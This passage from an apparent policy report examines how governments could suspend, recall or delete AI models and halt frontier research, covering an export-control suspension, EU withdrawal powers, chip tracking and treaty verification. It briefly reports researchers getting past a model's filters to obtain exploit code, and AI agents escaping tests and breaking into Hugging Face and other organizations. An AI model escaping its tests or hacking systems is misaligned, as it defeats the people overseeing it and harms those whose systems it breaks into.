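Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. According to Gizmodo, the company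 had less than ninety minutes to comply. It switched off both models for every customer that night.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If Halden received the same order with three months' notice, it could ask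 its customers for identity documents and keep serving Americans.

The department probably did not have this power. The rule about foreigners inside the country applies when someone "releases" technology to them, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal case strongest for the weights and arguable for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. He thinks it far from clear that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already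 cover it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters and had it find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks said this gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that other models on sale could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

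Anthropic's later tests supported its position on the narrow point, since even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release. Both claims can be true if the bypass reached only abilities that weaker models share. But Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a bypass that unlocks much more, so officials had some reason to worry about later bypasses.

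On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also causes more interruptions to ordinary programming work.

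Some customers suffered in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The company sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The order was meant to improve security, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Other developers went back to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, which The Next Web calls a significant downgrade for programming.

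Legion probably exaggerated its losses, as Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and came back eight days after the company sued. The suspension still shows that a government can shut off a closed model in an evening, even on disputed legal grounds, because a large company would rather obey than risk the penalties. It is much weaker evidence about a general withdrawal, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. Anthropic also kept the weights, since it could not otherwise have restored the service in a day.

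### From ending access to destroying the weights

Suppose the government orders Halden to destroy Marlin. Ending access is the easiest part, and it also stops most agents built on Marlin, because they need a new response from Halden's servers at each step. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher, similarly says in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But Halden may also sell Marlin through cloud companies and software firms that offer it under other names. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for model aliases and automatic fallbacks, and to check whether any supplier was still passing requests to the suspended models.

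Customers then have to move their work elsewhere. A programming team may need only a few minutes, because most coding agents now work with many models. According to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026), a team can switch by changing the address the agent sends its requests to. The hospital would take longer because it would have to test another model's discharge letters, check that the new supplier may handle patients' records, and retrain the staff who review the drafts. If the government withdrew every general-purpose model, the hospital would have nothing to switch to. The government could reduce the damage by closing Marlin to new customers first and giving hospitals the latest deadline.

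Halden also has to find every copy of the weights. If it serves customers from 10,000 H100s and each copy of Marlin occupies four of them, 2,500 copies are running at once. These disappear when Halden restarts the machines. Stored copies are harder to deal with. They include backups, files at cloud partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and versions saved during training. A version saved in the last week of training could be nearly as capable as the finished model, so Halden would have to delete those too.

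Ordinary deletion often leaves a file's contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Encryption works better because Halden can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, even those it has forgotten. This works only if nobody ever saved an unencrypted copy or kept a spare key. OpenAI encrypted the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, but the encrypted model still exists, and anyone who still has the key can restore it.

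The government would have the most trouble verifying the result. An inspector can watch Halden erase a copy, but can't see that no other copy exists. Suppose Halden and its partners have 500 stored copies, and inspectors have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent,

and on average they miss five. One is enough to restart the service. Inspectors would therefore need records of who had copied the files, along with rewards for employees who report a hidden copy and severe penalties for executives who keep one.

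### Retired models and deletion orders

AI companies often withdraw models for commercial reasons, though they usually have a replacement ready. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained of broken workflows, while others felt they had lost someone they knew. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Removing it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 was much easier because nearly everyone had already moved to a newer model. By OpenAI's count, only about 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If a government withdrew every model, users would have no newer one to move to, so the reaction would probably be closer to that of August 2025, and much larger.

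Retiring a model also leaves its weights in existence. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make them available again. A government that wanted the weights destroyed would have to override such promises.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 it reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement required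 Rite Aid to delete models built from the system's images and tell outside companies to delete theirs.

These orders show that an American regulator can require a company to destroy a model as well as the data behind it. They are a poor guide to how well such an order would work for Marlin. The companies' systems were narrow, few outsiders had copies, and none of the companies depended on the model for most of its income. Halden might lose billions of dollars by deleting Marlin, so it would have a far stronger motive to keep a copy. The commission acted because the companies had misused people's data or harmed customers with a particular system. A government that wanted to delete a lawfully trained model because of what it might help people build would probably need a new law.

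### What the European Union can order

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

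The Commission seems likely to use this power rarely. It says its AI Office's first choice is technical discussions with developers, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. During these discussions a developer can promise to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the promise legally binding. Such a promise would suit Halden if the problem were a weak filter, because the hospital could keep using Marlin while Halden repaired the filter.

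In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting a system back from the people who have it or disabling it. The two differ little for a closed model, because Halden does both when it cuts off European customers. But with Marlin Mini, Halden can take down its own download page and still can't disable a copy on someone's computer in Lyon. Article 93 doesn't mention deleting weights, and the Commission's authority ends at the EU market. Halden could keep selling Marlin in the United States, and some Europeans would reach it through a virtual private network, as Italians did during the 2023 block.

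*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could test its new powers in December by opening formal investigations into the agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other organizations. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that an exemption for research covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission could stop Europeans from using ChatGPT but could not restrict the experiments that led to the break-ins.

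### Copies on other people's computers

Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models exist. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. That figure includes repeat downloads, since a company's servers may fetch the same file many times, but it excludes copies passed on privately. Users also compress models, retrain them and merge them with others, which changes the file's digital fingerprint, so a search for Marlin Mini's exact file would not find the altered versions.

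A recall of Marlin Mini would also fail because anyone who kept the file could post it for everybody else. If 100,000 people hold the model and 99.9 percent of them delete it, 100 people could still do this. By contrast, a manufacturer that repairs 99.9 percent of its faulty cars has removed 99.9 percent of the danger.

The export rules that stopped Fable 5 probably wouldn't help either, because they exempt software that is already widely available to the public, a description that fits a free download better than a paid service. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), adds that earlier attempts to restrict software exports have generally failed, including the American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s.

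Hardware is more of an obstacle, at least for the largest models. The table gives three examples from 2026. The figures for Kimi K2.7-Code and North Mini Code come from The New Stack, and Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November. The memory figure for North Mini Code assumes two bytes per weight, and the one for Qwen assumes half a byte, a common level of compression for home use.

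| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 1 trillion | 595 GB | A server with eight H100s |
| North Mini Code | 30 billion | About 60 GB | One H100 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | About 14 GB | A good laptop |

An eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but a criminal can rent one by the hour. The open-weight models that need such servers now perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on one widely used index, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable 5, a closed model. If that is true, part of Fable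 5's ability had already been copied into a file that no order to Anthropic could recall.

Governments could still make open-weight models much less common. Many people who use these models never download them but pay a company to run them in a data center. A hosting ban would close those services and make sites such as Hugging Face remove the files. Suppose 95 percent of Marlin Mini's use passes through hosts in countries that enforce the ban. Most of that use would end, but the other 5 percent would include use by many of the people with the strongest reasons to hide. The ban would therefore protect a teenager from a harmful chatbot better than it would protect the hospital from a ransom gang.

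Liability would work similarly. If the law made anyone who ran a banned model pay for the harm it caused, the hospital's insurer would insist that the hospital delete its copy. The ransom gang already risks prison, so liability wouldn't deter it. Liability for developers could deter Halden from publishing another open-weight model, but it couldn't undo the release of the old one, and an American court would have little power over a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

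Chip controls could limit how widely people run the largest models. A government that knew where the big servers were could forbid their owners to run Kimi K3, and a fraud ring sending millions of messages would then struggle to find enough computing power. A person who wants help with a single attack needs far less of it. Controls on data-center chips also have no effect on laptops, and the models that fit on a laptop keep improving. A ban on new open-weight releases would do more to stop that improvement than any attempt to collect the old files.

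### If only closed models were withdrawn

If a government withdrew closed models first because they are much easier to withdraw, many users would still have a cheap alternative in open-weight models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, a gap that wouldn't matter much for writing discharge letters. Open-weight models already produced 69.1 percent of the traffic that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and many large companies buy directly from the developers.

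The June suspension may be an example of users moving in this way. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on OpenRouter's traffic, finds that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent two weeks later. The share of GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 percent, and the post concludes that these models took Anthropic's customers.

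GLM-5.2 probably drew more users to GLM than the suspension did. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the suspension began, GLM traffic was slightly below its usual level. It jumped about fivefold on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. Anthropic's share also ended the month only 1.5 points below the 19.1 percent it held in the week before Fable 5 appeared. However, customers could still buy Opus 4.8. Far more of them would have had to move if they had lost every closed model.

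Such a move could increase misuse. Suppose Marlin receives 10,000 requests a day for help with a cyberattack, and Halden's filters block 95 percent of them, so 500 get through. If the government withdraws Marlin and a fifth of the requests go to an open-weight model with no filters, 2,000 a day get an answer. If both models' answers are equally useful to attackers, withdrawal increases misuse whenever the share of requests that move is larger than the share the filters miss, which here is 5 percent. But the open-weight model may give less useful help. If its answers were only a quarter as likely to lead to a successful attack, withdrawing Marlin would not change the expected number of successful attacks in this example.

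The harm to vulnerable users could increase too. Nobody can repair a downloaded model remotely or step in when someone's conversation with it turns dangerous. A government could prevent some of the shift by shutting down commercial hosts of open-weight models on the same day as the proprietary services. This would work only if China took part, since its companies make many of the best open-weight models and could keep serving foreign customers from their own data centers.

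## Whether research can be halted

Governments that can't recall Marlin Mini could still try to stop anyone from building something better. They could control the chips that developers train on, or the research that makes training more efficient. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does both, because a model's ability depends roughly on

computation used in training × efficiency of the training methods,

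and developers can increase either one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. It also cites a 2024 study in which better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six a year. If governments banned only the research, Halden could buy more chips. If they limited only the chips, Halden could wait for better methods.

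### Finding the chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Under their proposal, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule wouldn't affect someone with a gaming PC. A company with a few dozen H100s might have to move them to a larger site, but it would still own them and could use them remotely.

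Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Governments would make owners report them, check the reports against sales records and look for undeclared sites by satellite. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters, which also use a lot of power, to check that none was secretly housing chips. Small clusters would be hard to find by their power use, since a hundred chips use less than a supermarket.

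How long a hidden cluster needs for a training run depends on its speed. If training uses half of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them take

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks, to reach the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. They need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' own figures are half as long because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chip does about twice as fast. The table gives the times for larger clusters, along with Scher and colleagues' schedule for finding them.

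| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |

This schedule leaves a gap in the first months. Someone with 900 chips could finish a run at the upper limit in 26 days, but authorities might not find a cluster of that size until day 100. Governments could narrow the gap by tracking chips before the treaty takes effect, as Scher and colleagues recommend, but smuggling would make this tracking harder. The researchers estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if inspectors found 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips, someone who brought the remaining 1,000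 together could reach the limit in 23 days.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing, because the treaty lets companies keep running old models. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. Running a finished model requires much less communication, since each copy of Marlin runs on only four chips. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups could serve users but couldn't easily train a large model together. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

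Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear. A model being trained this way spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use, and its weights change only between batches of attempts. Reruns raise a different problem, because inspectors would need the original inputs, and Marlin's include patients' notes. Chips that could securely report their own use would make both problems easier to solve. Scher and colleagues think such chips would take another two to five years to develop, so the treaty would at first depend on inspectors at the sites.

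### Why a limit on computation isn't enough

Even perfect control of the chips would become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after five years a fixed limit permits what once took

3⁵ = 243

times as much. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could then achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice the upper limit. A model as capable as Marlin would need only 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in about six months. That would still be illegal without approval, but the authorities would have little chance of noticing. This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban the research as well.

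The threefold figure is quite uncertain. It comes from the same 2024 study as the range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level of ability with different amounts of computation. It finds yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method "quite unreliable". Because the savings compound, small differences in the yearly rate become very large after five years.

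| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What a fixed limit permits after five years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 times as much |
| 3-fold | 243 times |
| 6-fold | 7,776 times |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times |

Progress might also slow under a limit, because many improvements work well only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that ten years of new methods may have made training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP were banned, researchers might never find such improvements or be able to use them. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred-millionth of the treaty's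 limit, so results at that scale are weak evidence of how much progress would continue just below the limit.

A recent result from Magic, a small company, suggests that better training methods could greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP that predicts text about as well as the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴. Under the draft treaty, DeepSeek's training run would be illegal, while Magic's would need only approval and could be completed on sixteen chips in seven and a half months. However, Magic's model was much worse at mathematics. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it solved 31 percent of a set of competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model, which had probably had far more of that training, solved 65 percent. A larger Magic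 model solved 72 percent, but it took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would exceed the treaty's limit.

The pace may have increased this year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's data to show that the error in its models' predictions of text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI may also have used more chips, so this doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump may not happen again. Even then, a government that set a limit now would be unwise to assume that the pace won't exceed threefold a year.

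### Policing researchers

A research ban would need to cover a wide range of work, because one that covered only the design of neural networks would miss much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Reinforcement learning matters too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability.

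Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on faster AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

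To check that the ban was working, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences. Governments could probably keep track of the 5,000, but tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI, too many to interview. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Cold War, an international center funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

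The treaty would also rely on whistleblowers. It would void any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people work on it, the chance that nobody does is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent.

With ten people, it is 90 percent. The draft is therefore much better suited to catching a large laboratory than a small group with a new idea. A government could also reduce its odds of being caught by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

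Under the proposed treaty, inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours if a tip seemed credible. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because the treaty is meant to reassure two countries that don't trust each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against it.

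Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers. The treaty would allow the same measures against a member that broke the rules. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. A threat of force might deter a small country without nuclear weapons, but would be far less credible against China or the United States.

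### Freedom, privacy and automated research

Scher and colleagues concede that research restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea". Under such restrictions, a professor could break the law by teaching a more efficient training method, even without using a large computer. In the United States, a ban would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the freedom of speech.

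The strength of this objection depends partly on where improvements come from. If they require large experiments, controlling chips would stop most of them, and a ban on teaching or publishing would add little. If a few people with 16 chips can find them, the ban would matter more but would also be much harder to enforce. A government could begin with the milder steps of ending public funding and asking journals not to publish the most dangerous methods.

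The other civil liberties objection is that a government could use its new powers to watch critics as well as AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. Independent courts and a narrow list of what inspectors may collect would reduce the risk in a democracy, but probably not in China.

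Interviews and employment records are also useless against AI systems that do research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models weren't clearly capable of speeding up AI research much. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has since roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of computing power hasn't yet held it back. He thinks such a shortage could become a problem later. Under the treaty it would, since an AI system doing research needs chips to test its ideas, just as a human researcher does.

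But Magic tests each change by training three models of different sizes, and some useful tests may be small enough to run on unmonitored chips. Suppose Halden used a twentieth of its capacity to run Marlin as a team of researchers and tested the ideas on a cluster of 16 chips elsewhere. Inspectors at Halden's data center would see only a model answering requests. They would have to read those requests, including the hospital's, to learn what they were about.

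### What governments have done so far

No government has halted AI research, but the United States has begun to control who uses its chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a license if they are in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad.

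The rule shows that governments can regulate rented computing power as well as exported chips. It also gives data center operators a reason to find out who their customers are, which a treaty would also require. But it slows only one side, since Halden could go on training Marlin 2. China may also be less willing to accept American inspectors while the United States is trying to keep it behind.

Talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with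 AI, but Voice of America (2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement included this. A channel for incidents could be useful if another agent breaks out of a test, but it is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into each other's data centers.

The data center bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March would go further within the United States. The Senate draft covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Companies could not build or upgrade such sites. The moratorium would end only after Congress had required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI, shared the industry's wealth with the public, and passed a law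 explicitly lifting the moratorium. New sites would also have to use union labor and avoid raising electricity bills.

Halden could still train Marlin 2 on its existing 10,000 chips, though the ban on upgrades would have more effect as the chips aged. The bill would also prohibit exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which at present might mean almost every country. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, power, noise and wages, but the bill doesn't require the reports to cover what the chips are training, which is the information a government would most need to verify a halt.

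### A treaty that held and one that leaked

The START treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent for controlling hardware. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged lists of where these were, shared data from test flights and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The United States and Russia had both met the limits by the December 2001 deadline. The treaty worked partly because inspectors could count missiles and partly because both governments wanted fewer of them after the Cold War.

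The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western officials had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

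If each of those workers had had a 1 percent chance of speaking out every year, the program could hardly have stayed secret for a month. It stayed secret because Soviet scientists risked prison if they talked and struggled to leave the country. Asylum and protection for families would help with both problems, but only for people who could get out.

A halt on AI would resemble the START nuclear arms treaty in its control of large data centers and the Biological Weapons Convention in its control of research. A laboratory that improves medical software can look much like one that improves general-purpose models, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine institute. AI research is easier to inspect in one respect, because researchers need large numbers of chips to get the full benefit of most discoveries. That advantage would shrink each year if the research continued.

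### Ending a halt

Governments would also have to decide when to end a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies which achievements would end it. They mostly set a fixed term or let a country withdraw. Such provisions are a poor model for a halt meant to last only until AI is safe.

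The conditions for ending a halt that would best reflect the danger are also hard to agree on. Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge whether safety research had advanced enough, but a country might not accept its verdict. They could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause one deliberately. Years without incidents from today's models would also be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

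Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider was about to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long.

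A five-year halt would give researchers time to study existing models, and a country may sign more readily if it isn't committing itself for decades. But governments may have little to show after five years, especially if the organization takes two of them to hire staff and agree on its methods. A country that wanted to resume development could then reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the halt expire. Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree to any change, so either could keep the limits in place long after the other thought them unnecessary.

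## Where law and campaigners draw the line between narrow and general AI

Most people who want to withdraw general-purpose models, or stop anyone from building new ones, would let narrow systems continue. Officials would have to decide which systems are narrow. They could judge a system by how much computation was used to train it, by what it can do, or by what people may use it for. Developers could get around any of these tests, and some would ban systems that the tests' supporters want to keep.

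### Training size

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

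The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would treat it as narrow if it does nothing else well. The same goes for models that only read text aloud or write songs. A model below 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it does many different things well. Chess and weather models normally fail the test because they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

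The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples, built by academic groups and research nonprofits, weren't typical of the ones it wanted to regulate.

The definition determines who must document a model and publish a summary of its training data, so a mistake mostly means some paperwork for a company. If governments used it to decide which models to destroy, a company would lose its product because of a mistake. The Act also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market, so a ban that copied this definition would probably not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

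Stop AI's two caps, 10²⁵ FLOP at first and 10¹² later, are much simpler, but they catch far more than the group seems to intend. Stop AI expects the lower one to allow "some innovation of domain-specific AI tools". The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, needed only a 100,000th as much. That is still 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 200 million times the lower cap. A network with 100,000 weights that learns to read handwritten digits from 60,000 pictures, seeing each one ten times, needs about

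6 × 100,000 × 600,000 = 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

The lower cap would therefore allow a program that reads postcodes but not one that helps design medicines.

Developers can evade a limit on size by getting more ability from less computation. Suppose Halden uses Marlin to write 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a new model with 3 billion weights on them. The training takes

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²² FLOP,

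just under the European threshold, though the small model may have picked up many of Marlin's abilities. Aguirre would close this gap by also counting the computation behind the training data. Marlin's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then count toward the new model's total, making it more than 300 times as large. His method relies on honest records, and a company that had secretly copied a rival's model would have every reason to falsify them.

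Further training creates another gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Marlin, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the amount treated as a sign that a new model is general-purpose. The rule spares small businesses some paperwork, but under a freeze it would let Halden's customers keep improving Marlin on a very large scale.

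### Measured ability

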